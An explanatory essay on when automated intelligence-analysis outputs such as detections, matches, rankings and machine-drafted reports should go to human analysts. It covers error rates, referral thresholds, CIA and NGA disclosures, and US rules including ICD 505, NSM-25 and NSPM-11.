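# When Automated Intelligence Analysis Should Go to a Human Analyst

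## What automated systems do in intelligence work, and where people review them

Intelligence analysis turns collected information, such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages and reports from human sources, into assessments that governments use to make decisions. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes this work as delegation in *AI and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. A military planner cannot inspect a foreign missile launcher in person, so an intelligence service photographs it (collection) and then works out what the pictures mean (analysis).

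Software now does part of both jobs. An automated analytic system is software that turns collected material into a result, which may be a detection, match, ranking, translation, summary or draft judgement. An agency can dismiss the result, act on it, or pass it to a human analyst, which is called referral. Escalation is when the analyst then passes it to a more senior or more specialised colleague.

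Agencies do not send every automated result to a human analyst because there are too many. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025) spoke of "millions" of detections a day at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US imagery and mapping agency, which he then directed. If people spent ten seconds on each of one million detections a day, the work would fill about 350 eight-hour shifts daily.

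### One satellite image, from collection to release

People at NGA and the satellites' operators first decide together where to point the satellites. Earlier results influence that choice because good collection depends on understanding where to look, as Whitworth told an interviewer in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. A missed detection can therefore mean that nobody orders a second picture the next day.

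When the image arrives, NGA runs computer vision on it, using software that has learned from examples to recognise objects in pictures. The software marks detections and, as Whitworth (2024) explained, sometimes also writes findings and text, including for images that no person is viewing at the time. To show how hard the task is, Whitworth compared it in the Cipher Brief interview with the camera at an airport passport gate, where the traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the view. The objects that NGA looks for fill about 0.02 per cent, and their owners are trying to hide them. In an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, 0.02 per cent is a patch about 140 pixels on a side.

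An analyst comes in after this first pass. In June 2026, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said that the computer helps the analyst know which images to look at and the analyst works out what they mean, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. NGA then structures the analyst's observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. So the analyst starts from a selection that software has already made, and a wrong reading that nobody corrects can go back into those systems as data.

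Release is the last step, and it can happen quickly. In remarks published by NGA, the agency's director described an operations centre that evaluates new imagery overnight, gives spoken warnings within seconds or minutes, and finishes written products before morning. A person may approve the product before it leaves the agency, or software may send it out. After release, recipients can still question the product and the agency can correct it.

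A person may thus look at a machine's result when choosing the next image, when deciding which detections deserve attention, when interpreting them, at release, and afterwards. This sequence may not last. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era*, a 2025 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should run at the same time and adapt to one another. An agency that worked this way could no longer rely on a gap between two stages as the place for a check, so it would have to build in a stop for one.

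### Four kinds of system

A detector marks where something of interest seems to appear in a body of material. NGA's computer vision is one example. For targeting, a detector has to distinguish between kinds of objects, such as a combatant's vehicle and a civilian's. For warning, it has to spot a departure from the usual pattern at a place, which is harder to define because it may be of a kind nobody has labelled before. Detectors typically err by flagging something harmless or missing something of interest.

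A matcher compares two items and estimates whether they come from the same person or thing. This is easier at a passport gate, which compares one face with one passport, than in a search of a large collection. If a matcher wrongly pairs two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, that means one mistake per 100,000 travellers at the gate. But when the same software compares one photograph with a list of a million people, it will return about ten wrong names on average, even if the person in the photograph is not on the list. The typical error is a convincing lookalike, and such errors become more common as the list grows.

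A ranker orders items so that people read the most promising first. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the US National Security Agency automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, which lets analysts sort through millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant fraction. A ranker can do harm without making a false statement. If analysts read only the top 200 messages and the important one is ranked 4,000th, nobody reads it, and there is no alert or written error to reveal the omission.

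A drafter is a language model, software that composes text, though here the term also covers systems that summarise or translate. The same article mentions the CIA's OSIRIS platform, which summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. A drafter's typical error is a false statement that reads well. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, also in *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), warns that generative models produce many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" and that analysts may give them too much weight because they sound authoritative. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Drafters' errors were once easier to catch. According to Breaking Defense, the best entry in a contest for machine-written intelligence reports, which the US Director of National Intelligence sponsored some years before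 ChatGPT, looked good but made little sense. Readers could notice that from the text alone, but to find a current model's errors they may have to check the sources.

Agencies chain these systems together, and their errors combine. For example, a translation system can render a threat as a joke, which leads the ranking system to place the message low. The drafting system then leaves it out because it summarises only the messages near the top. An analyst who checks the summary against the messages it cites will not find the error, because the mistranslated message is not among them.

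### Before release, after release, or by sample

Review before release means that a person must approve a result before it goes out. According to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the organiser's own summary of an April 2026 conference in Washington, the retired CIA executive Wayne McCool favoured this arrangement there. He argued that analysts should be free to experiment without exposing policymakers to unrefined machine output. Such review delays results. In a 2025 speech, Whitworth mentioned an Army ambition for units to make a thousand decisions an hour about choosing and dismissing targets, with the help of NGA's targeting system, Maven. He also described a targeting team of 20 people. If a team that size divided up a thousand decisions an hour, with one person looking at each, every decision would get 72 seconds.

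With review after release, the result goes out at once and a person who can correct or withdraw it checks it later. This works when a correction can arrive before the error does harm. A wrong entry in a database of port facilities can wait a few hours for correction, but correcting a wrong identification is too late once it has led to an air strike. People in the field often call review before release "human in the loop" and use "human on the loop" for supervision in which the machine proceeds unless someone steps in. *Human-On-The-Loop*, by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, begins its discussion of automated imagery work with an observation from 1983 that automating the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. An analyst who steps in only occasionally may have to handle the worst cases without the background that routine ones used to provide.

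In review by sampling, an analyst examines a random selection of results, including ones the system dismissed, to estimate how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system dismisses 50,000 detections in a week, and an analyst examines 500 of them and finds two that were genuine. The best estimate is that the system dismissed about 200 genuine detections that week, but with only two found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700. The agency recovers the two that the analyst found, but the sample doesn't identify the others that the system probably dismissed by mistake.

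NGA also reviews models before it relies on their results. Whitworth said in his speech that it had accredited two by May 2025 under a pilot programme for imagery models. Accreditation can show that a model performs well under test conditions, but not that a particular detection is correct.

### The vocabulary of error

In this invented example, an agency cuts a day's imagery into 10,000 tiles, 20 of which contain a missile launcher. The detector flags 18 of those 20 tiles and another 100 that contain no launcher. Those 100 are false positives, harmless items that the software flags as genuine. The two launchers it doesn't flag are misses.

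The base rate is the share of genuine items among all those the system processes, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent. It strongly affects how likely a flag is to be right. This detector finds nine launchers in ten and wrongly flags only about one empty tile in a hundred, but only 18 of its 118 flags, or 15 per cent, are right. If the same software is run over a missile base where 200 tiles in 10,000 contain a launcher, it flags 180 of them and 98 empty tiles, so 65 per cent of its flags are right. An analyst who learned to trust the detector at the missile base will therefore trust it far too much over open desert.

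Many systems attach a probability to each result. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the results prove correct. If the software gives each of 100 image tiles a 70 per cent chance of containing a launcher, and about 70 of them do, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 40 do, it is overconfident, and anyone who takes "70 per cent" at face value will act too readily.

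A referral threshold is the score or condition at which a result must go to a person. Suppose the detector scores every tile from 0 to 1, and the agency refers every tile that scores 0.5 or more. Analysts then receive the 118 tiles above and find 18 launchers. If the agency lowers the threshold to 0.3, they might receive 400 tiles and find 19. At 0.8 they might receive 40 and find 14. A lower threshold takes more of the analysts' time but leaves fewer launchers unseen. The software cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how much harm a missed launcher would do.

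### What the CIA and NGA have disclosed

Much of what the public knows about the use of these systems comes from speeches. On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security.

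Other accounts differ on how much people were involved in the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written "without human involvement". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays an article in Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". These descriptions conflict if they refer to the same step, but they may refer to different ones. Software might have written every sentence of a report that one person commissioned and another read before it went out. Calling the report "generated" doesn't establish whether anyone checked it.

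It is also unclear what kind of report this was. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, describes the report as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. If so, the report may have passed on collected information without offering a finished assessment, and would be a smaller step than the headlines suggest. The other accounts do not confirm this detail, give the report's subject, or explain how anyone checked it. The speech is therefore good evidence that the CIA can produce such a report, but it only weakly supports the claim that the agency has stopped reviewing them.

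Ellis said that within about two years the CIA will build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms. They will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. They will also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. He said the software would not do analysts' thinking for them and that people would still make the key decisions. The CIA's director made the same point in June, while also promising to take "smart risks" and correct course as needed (Ratcliffe, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026).

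The reassurance is harder to apply than it sounds, partly because Ellis did not define a key decision in any of these accounts. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, and the part a busy reader is most likely to read. An analyst who edits a machine's draft of them still decides, but starts from the machine's wording and from material the machine has sorted.

In June 2025 Whitworth said that NGA was circulating products labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) to readers who included the highest levels of government. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the standard label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. The distinction matters because software may distribute an image that an analyst has studied closely. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this so they could ask further questions,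 which leaves part of the review to them. NGA would not release the label's full text.

Whitworth named three areas in which a human may need to double-check a model's output: targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. He did not say whether that check has to come before release. In his Cipher Brief interview, he gave no error rates and measured progress by speed, saying that the delay in running NGA's models had improved by 80 per cent in a year. That figure does not show how many objects the models miss or how many of their flags are false.

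Both agencies promise that people will keep control of what matters most, but neither explains in these statements how an analyst should recognise it. This leaves open which results a person must see, how soon, and with what power to change them.

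## Telling routine processing from work that needs contextual judgement

An agency can begin by sorting its tasks rather than its software, because the same language model may translate a shipping notice and draft an assessment of a foreign leader's plans. Translating the notice is routine processing. The assessment needs contextual judgement, which means interpreting a result using knowledge that is not in the processed data, such as the leader's past behaviour or a source's motives.

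### Five questions to ask about a task

The first question is whether the task has a right answer that somebody can check. Two people counting the aircraft in a photograph should get the same number, and if they don't, they can count again. A judgement about what a general intended last March can't be checked this way. When answers can be checked, an agency can measure how often its software gets them wrong.

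The measurement also requires many past cases like the present one. Suppose software has handled 300 comparable cases without a mistake. Its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, because software with that error rate would make no mistakes in 300 cases about one time in twenty. One country will rarely have launched even six surprise attacks, and a perfect record on six cases is compatible, by the same standard, with an error rate as high as 39 per cent.

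Supervised machine learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled, already suited some tasks decades ago. According to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), the CIA observed the Soviets using it to judge quickly how serious burn injuries were. The task suited this method because hospitals see many burns, doctors learn how each one healed, and no one is trying to mislead the software.

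Possible deception matters even when the software has an excellent record, because people do arrange missile launchers to mislead it, and the record describes only the cases in the test. A detector that errs on 2 per cent of ordinary images may err on most images of inflatable decoys, and an adversary who discovers this will buy more of them.

A result can also be accurate but mean little without other information. Software may translate "the parcel is with my cousin" perfectly, but the translation doesn't show whether there is a parcel. An analyst might work that out from how the two people usually talk, or from knowing that the speaker has no cousins.

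Whether the agency can undo an error is a separate question from how hard the task is, because errors in easy tasks can have terrible consequences. If the decision to bomb an airfield depends on a count of aircraft, a second person should repeat the count. That person needs a clear image and enough time, but may not need to know anything about the country's politics.

A task is routine if the agency knows the error rate, has reason to believe that it still holds, and can tolerate it. All three conditions must be met, so it would be a mistake to add up the answers as a score. The agency can measure an error rate when results can be checked and past cases are plentiful, but deception or missing context can make that rate a poor guide to the case at hand. The agency can tolerate a higher rate when errors are easier to undo.

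### The questions applied to six tasks

| Task | Can someone check the answer? | Many similar past cases? | Might an adversary deceive? | Does the meaning depend on outside facts? | Can the agency undo an error? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting aircraft | Yes, by recounting | Yes | Sometimes, with decoys or covers | Not for the count itself | Usually, until someone acts on it | Routine, unless decoys are plausible |
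| Translating an intercept | Mostly; linguists may differ over slang | Yes for common languages, few for rare dialects | Sometimes, with code words | Often, for jokes and allusions | Yes, while the agency keeps the original and nobody has acted | Routine for plain passages, judgement for the rest |
| Matching a name | Yes, if other records exist | Yes | Yes, with aliases | Often | Yes for a database entry, not fully for an arrest | Software proposes a match, a person accepts it |
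| Summarising reporting | Each statement, yes; the choice of what to omit, only partly | Yes | Yes, if a source is lying | Often | Until a reader relies on it | Routine for listing contents, judgement for weighing them |
| Judging intent | Rarely, and late | Few | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Judgement |
| Warning of attack | Only afterwards, and not always then | Very few | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Software raises the alert, a person interprets it |

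Most of these tasks involve both routine processing and contextual judgement. For example, software summarising three reports of troops moving at night can accurately state that the reports agree. An analyst who knows that all three came from the same informant, through different agencies, will treat them as a single report.

Warnings of attack are hard to score even in hindsight. If a government acts on a warning and the attacker stands down, the record shows a warning and no attack, just as it would for a false alarm. Software trained on such records would learn to stop giving the kind of warning that had worked.

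The division also helps explain why automation has advanced unevenly. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* cites full-motion video, continuous footage that once required extensive manual work, as an area that AI is changing. It describes tradecraft, the methods analysts use to reach and test conclusions, as a primary constraint on performance. Both findings are roughly what one would expect from the table.

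### A correct count with three explanations

In an invented example, a detector reports 95 vehicles at a foreign army base that usually holds about 40. An analyst counts them herself and also gets 95, so the detector is right.

The army may be holding an exercise, preparing to deploy the vehicles to fight at the border, or staging a deception by parking them in view of satellites to draw attention from somewhere else. All three would put 95 vehicles at the base.

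A better detector would not help the analyst choose among the three explanations. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If the analyst would expect to see 95 vehicles about equally often under all three, the count leaves their relative probabilities about the same.

She therefore has to use other information. The brigade has gathered here for an exercise every September in most of the past ten years, and relations with the neighbouring country are tense but no worse than last year. Before looking further, she puts the chance of an exercise at 80 per cent, a deployment at 15 and a deception at 5.

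Next she asks what would look different under each explanation. An army that expects casualties needs somewhere to treat them, so she requests another image, looks for a field hospital and finds one. From what she knows of this army, she estimates how often a hospital would appear under each explanation, multiplies each estimate by that explanation's starting probability, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

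| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of seeing a field hospital | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 80% | 10% | 0.080 | 40% |
| Deployment | 15% | 70% | 0.105 | 52.5% |
| Deception | 5% | 30% | 0.015 | 7.5% |

A deployment is now the most likely explanation, but only by a small margin, so an accurate report would present the exercise as a serious alternative. The result depends heavily on her estimates. If this army set up a hospital in 40 per cent of its exercises, an exercise would remain the most likely explanation, at about 73 per cent.

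Software can do the simple arithmetic, but the analyst had to think of deception, supply the starting probabilities and know which further observation would separate the explanations. Hospital tents are easy to fake, so if she suspects staging she will look for something harder to fake, such as surgeons leaving the civilian hospitals in the nearest city. She may also telephone a defence attaché, who says that the host government privately announced an exercise last week. She then has to decide how far to believe the announcement, since a government planning an attack would have reason to make the same one.

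A model given the brigade's history and the attaché's report could attempt much of this too. The example shows that the work needs context, but not that only a person can supply it.

### How far to hand over the reasoning

Intelligence officers disagree about how much of this reasoning to give to software, and several have set out their positions in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In Martin's terms for delegation, counting the vehicles is sensing and choosing among the explanations is sense-making. Agencies have always delegated parts of both to junior staff. But if an agency delegates the choice of explanation to software, a policymaker who could not visit the base cannot easily question the software either. The agency therefore needs reasons for trusting the software's choice, and it must be able to explain those reasons to the policymaker.

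Another argument in the journal is that generative AI has already blurred the division between processing and judgement. Better sensors gave analysts more to read but left the reasoning to them. A generative model contributes to the reasoning by suggesting hypotheses and arranging evidence into a story, and it begins to influence analysts while they are still working out what the problem is. Suppose the analyst in the vehicle example had asked for a summary of recent reports and received one headed "Annual exercise begins". That heading already contains a judgement about what the reports mean, and she might never have considered deception.

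This is a serious problem for any scheme that sorts tasks by name. An agency has to check what the software returns, and may need to instruct it to list vehicles, dates and places without explaining them. Proposed remedies include separating the model's contributions from the analyst's, recording the prompts, and using several models alongside human judgement so that the models do not all push analysts towards the same answer. Using several models will help less if they were trained on much the same text and make the same mistakes.

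The argument's claim that AI cannot think is weaker. That claim rests partly on the answer a language model gives when asked whether it can reason, which is that it generates patterns and cannot generate new knowledge. But a model's description of itself depends on the text it learned from and how its developers trained it, so neither this answer nor another model's description of itself as a brilliant reasoner would settle the question.

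In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about changing too slowly. He calls for a broad change in the craft of intelligence, describes six forms it could take, and warns that the US intelligence agencies may otherwise become obsolete before they notice. He gave a similar warning in *Agile Analysis* (2023), predicting that written papers, including the president's daily briefing, would soon be obsolete. Three years later, the CIA still writes papers and is planning software to help draft them, so the prediction looks premature at best.

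Schlickenmaier's view that analysts' value lies in their combination of expertise and creativity, not in the written product, has held up better. To make use of that combination, he proposed a seven-step process in which analysts and collection specialists would work with data engineers and software developers. An analyst who spends the morning counting vehicles has less time to consider why they are there. This is a good reason to automate the counting, but whether to automate the interpretation is a separate question.

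Others would redesign the whole sequence of work. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* argues that the cycle of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination suited a period when information was scarce and expert labour concentrated, and that using AI only to speed it up misses the larger opportunity. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes running these stages at the same time, with teams of officers and AI systems acting within their own missions without escalating decisions. Officers would at first verify the software's outputs. In the final phase, AI would independently detect and exploit opportunities to influence adversaries, while people focused on oversight and final decisions. *Emergent Intelligence* acknowledges that the proposal depends on substantial advances in AI.

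Such a team could report an exercise at the base within minutes. Whether the team was right might depend on the attaché's conversation, which could be in another team's files. Grunspan and colleagues would solve this by unifying the data so that information reaches whichever team needs it. But agencies restrict access to protect their sources. While they do, escalation remains a way to get a question to someone who has the missing file.

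The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, also favours speed. He said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, according to *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He is right that none exists, and human analysts make mistakes too. But the agency can correct course only if it notices that something has gone wrong, and it is easier to notice that aircraft were miscounted than that someone's intentions were misread.

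Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that platforms which reward speed and easily readable products gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors, so the loss may go unnoticed. The September build-up fits his description. An analyst who calls it an exercise every year without looking further will be quick and usually right, and her record will look excellent until the year the build-up is a real deployment.

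### Whether analysts can foresee a machine's errors

If analysts could predict where a system is likely to fail, an agency could hand over more work to it and keep people for the rest. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that analysts can and should make such predictions. Working at the research organisation RAND for the US Department of the Air Force, they examined how the department could combine several kinds of intelligence to find, fix and track targets over the next decade. They identified the main difficulties in the present process, assessed which of them AI could ease, compared ways of adopting AI, and worked through the risks of a hypothetical system.

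They advise learning the limits of a system's training data or of the knowledge its builders put into it. Suppose developers trained the vehicle detector on thousands of real trucks and no decoys. An analyst who knows this can expect it to count decoys as trucks, and can look more closely at bases where the adversary has used decoys. Otherwise, she has only the detector's score for each vehicle, which may be very high for a good decoy.

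Warren and colleagues also still see a role for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules written by people. One rule might send an analyst every increase of more than 50 per cent at a listed base. The rule is crude, and an adversary who learned of it could keep each increase to 45 per cent. But an analyst can read it and work out when it will fail, which is much harder with a large neural network.

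The study also advises the department to plan against the loss of sense-making skills, perhaps by building datasets on which analysts can practise recognising useful data. An analyst who has counted vehicles at the same base for three years may notice that they are parked in unusually neat rows, but a successor who receives only the total, 95, could not. It may therefore be worth keeping some routine counting manual as training, even where the software counts better.

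These findings are well suited to planning, but they do not measure how analysts perform. A notional system has no record of errors, so working through its risks cannot show how often analysts would foresee the mistakes of a real system. The study also concentrates on finding and tracking targets, where someone can often establish later what was there, so its conclusions may apply less well to judging a government's intentions.

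### Inability, missing information and responsibility

People often defend human review by saying that machines cannot exercise judgement. *The Analytic Edge*, an older brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, made the more careful claim that AI could automate and improve parts of strategic analysis but could not replicate all its complexities. Rules based on such claims can quickly become outdated. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) found that managers of analysts had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising documents, partly because they doubted that it added much to what highly trained analysts could do. It predicted that later systems would be capable of far more than those uses.

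The CIA announced an AI-generated report in April 2026, which is strong evidence against a rule that only people can draft reports. According to The Decoder, the agency had also tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some in data processing and translation. The report is weak evidence about AI's judgement, because public accounts don't include any measure of how good its conclusions were.

Forecasting offers a better test. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) says that analysts form judgements, prepare forecasts and generate insights, and it favours using forecasting methods to supplement established techniques rather than replace them. Its recommendations include designing questions carefully. An answer to "Will at least 30 of these vehicles leave for the border within 14 days?" can be scored, unlike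 an answer to "What does the army intend?"

In a forecasting tournament, contestants give probabilities for many such questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the vehicles leave and 0.49 if they stay. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

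If a model does worse than an agency's analysts, the agency could find out why by giving both the same file on each of 200 past military build-ups whose outcomes neither already knew. If the analysts still score better, the model is probably worse at the reasoning, although the analysts may also be drawing on things they remember. The agency would then add what analysts ordinarily have, such as attachés' reports and the brigade's history, and run the model again. If the model now does as well as the analysts, it had mainly lacked information.

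A good result would still cover only part of the work. In a tournament, someone has already written the questions, whereas the analyst in the vehicle example first had to think of the possibility of deception. Outcomes from ordinary years are also of little help in judging an adversary who changes his methods. The same doubts apply to human analysts, and an agency that has never scored their judgements does not know whether they are better than the model's.

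Missing information needs a different remedy from poor reasoning. The US National Academies describe analysts as seeking understanding within the range of material they can access, and software has the same limit. A model may lack an attaché's report because the agency restricts it, or because the attaché gave it by phone and never wrote it down. The agency can give the model a written report if it accepts the risk to the source. If the report was never written down, the agency needs the person who took the call, however capable the model becomes.

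Responsibility doesn't depend on performance. At a technology conference in Washington, Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, said that AI could speed up processing but asked who was taking on the risk and making the decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. If a minister calls up reservists because of a report on 95 vehicles that were only there for an exercise, the minister can ask the analyst who approved the report why she rejected that explanation. Her career may suffer if she was careless. A model can produce an explanation too, but it has no career to lose. The law may also require a named person to decide.

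An agency should record why it refers each kind of result to an analyst. If the model lacks a file, the referral can end once the model has the file and has been shown to use it properly. If the problem is poor reasoning, the agency should test each new model and reconsider the referral. If the referral exists because a person must answer for the decision, it should stay even if the model outscores every analyst at the agency. That kind of referral requires an analyst who understands the model's interpretation well enough to reject it.

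## What the rules reserve for a person, and what readers must be told

Laws and policies can require a person to examine certain kinds of results, whatever confidence score the software gives them. An agency should list these mandatory referrals before it sets any thresholds, since a face match that scores 0.99 still has to go to a person if the law requires human review.

Many rules that seem to require human review only make someone answerable for the outcome. An instruction on software development, which the Pentagon's chief information officer approved in August 2026, contains both kinds of rule. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI generates or changes, but that provision alone doesn't require anyone to read the code before releasing it. The instruction also requires a person to review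 and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety, so releasing such a change unread would break the rule even if the code worked.

An agency can test whether a rule requires human review by supposing that someone relied on a result nobody had looked at. If that would break the rule, the result belongs on the list of those that must go to a person. If it would not, the rule only creates accountability, and the agency has to decide for itself whether to refer the result.

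Accountability can still lead to review, because an official who will have to answer for a mistaken arrest has a reason to order a check. That incentive is weaker for errors that officials rarely have to answer for, such as a misreading of a foreign leader's intentions that nobody discovers for ten years.

### What Directive 505 requires of US agencies

The main US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025. Section D.6 covers the role of people.

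Under D.6, personnel remain responsible and accountable for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. An analyst who forwards 200 machine-translated messages without reading them is accountable for any errors, but does not break this provision by leaving them unread.

Personnel must also be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace an AI finding "when appropriate". Analysts don't have to use this power, but the requirement limits how an agency can build its systems. For example, software that sends ship identifications straight to a naval headquarters, with no way for analysts to stop or withdraw them, would be hard to reconcile with D.6. Adding a "reject" button would bring it much closer to compliance, even if analysts never used it.

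Analysts can make little use of their power to reject a finding if they cannot see the evidence for it. The directive also requires agencies to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable, so an analyst who doubts a sentence in a machine's summary should be able to find the messages behind it.

D.6 is stricter about disclosure. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. An agency may leave out the notice only if operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. For example, labeling a translation from a rare dialect might reveal that the agency has software for that dialect.

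The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced", so it's unclear whether the term covers the ranking systems described earlier. If an analyst writes a report by hand after reading the 200 messages that software ranked highest, a reader might well want to know how those messages were selected. But if the agency labels every product that involved ranking software, nearly every product will carry the label and readers will learn to ignore it. An agency could instead add a line on selection to a label like NGA's, such as "software chose the 200 messages that the analyst read, out of 50,000".

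A label also doesn't replace review by an analyst, because the reader usually has less time and no access to the original material.

Except for its risk-management rules, the directive, including D.6, doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public and that an agency uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as the public. For example, if an analyst translates a foreign newspaper article on a free website, the directive doesn't require a label on the translation, even though the website may make more mistakes than the agency's own software. An agency that wants its labels to be reliable should cover such tools in its own policy.

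Section D.5.b also lets agencies waive "minimum risk management practices", such as testing before use. They must normally report each waiver within three days to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The waiver provision does not mention D.6, so on a plain reading an agency cannot use it to drop a label or take away an analyst's ability to reject a finding.

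The Department of Homeland Security, which screens travellers and enforces immigration law, has a much broader waiver. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that waivers need no independent review and never expire. His objection also matters for a list of cases that must go to an analyst, because one official can remove an entry that rests only on such a directive.

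### Analysis by AI alone under the 2024 framework

Directive 505 took its risk rules from National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, and from its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework had two rules about analysis that AI produces by itself.

It prohibited agencies from producing and disseminating reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings that let readers recognise this. It also presumed a use to be "high-impact" if AI was the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis. Before such a use, the agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. The agency also had to take steps against automation bias and set up a way to escalate decisions to senior leaders.

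Suppose software wrote an assessment of a foreign army's plans and sent it to a minister with no person involved. The rules allowed this only if the assessment came with a clear warning and the agency had followed the high-impact practices for the system. The framework did not require anyone to read that particular assessment. It called for "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", and an agency could argue that monthly checks on the system were enough oversight.

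The word "solely" weakened both rules. If an analyst corrected one date in the assessment, the agency could claim that the assessment no longer rested on AI alone. It might also make that claim about a summary no analyst had touched, arguing that human officers had written the underlying reports. A better rule would depend on whether a person had checked the main judgements against the evidence.

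The White House had not yet rescinded the framework when the CIA announced its AI-generated report in April 2026. Some accounts suggest that no person contributed to the report. Even if they are right, the CIA could have released it under the framework with a suitable warning.

The framework reserved some decisions for people. Software could not make the final decision on a person's immigration classification. Agencies could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Agencies could use software to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

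By contrast, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist was only presumed to be high-impact. A person therefore had to make the final decision to refuse someone entry to the United States, but not necessarily the decision to list them as a suspected terrorist, which could lead to the loss of their job or liberty. Under the framework, department heads were to add their own categories where needed, and listing suspected terrorists would have been an obvious addition.

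Its waivers were also narrower than Homeland Security's. They covered the risk-management practices but not the prohibitions. Each lasted no more than a year, though an agency could renew it. The chief AI officer had to justify each one in writing and could not delegate the power to grant waivers.

### NSPM-11 and the rules it replaced

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In a fact sheet explaining the decision, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

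NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI use respects the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed. An agency could meet both requirements by supervising the system after reports are released, so neither requires it to refer results to an analyst first. The memorandum bans the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but it does not list results that a person must see or require labels on machine-written reports.

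Section D.5.b of Directive 505 requires the intelligence agencies' risk framework to include, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices from NSM-25 and its companion document, which the president has now withdrawn. An agency that looks up the rule on analysis by AI alone will therefore find a reference to a rescinded text. The one-year limit on waivers has the same problem, because it was in the companion document and not in the directive.

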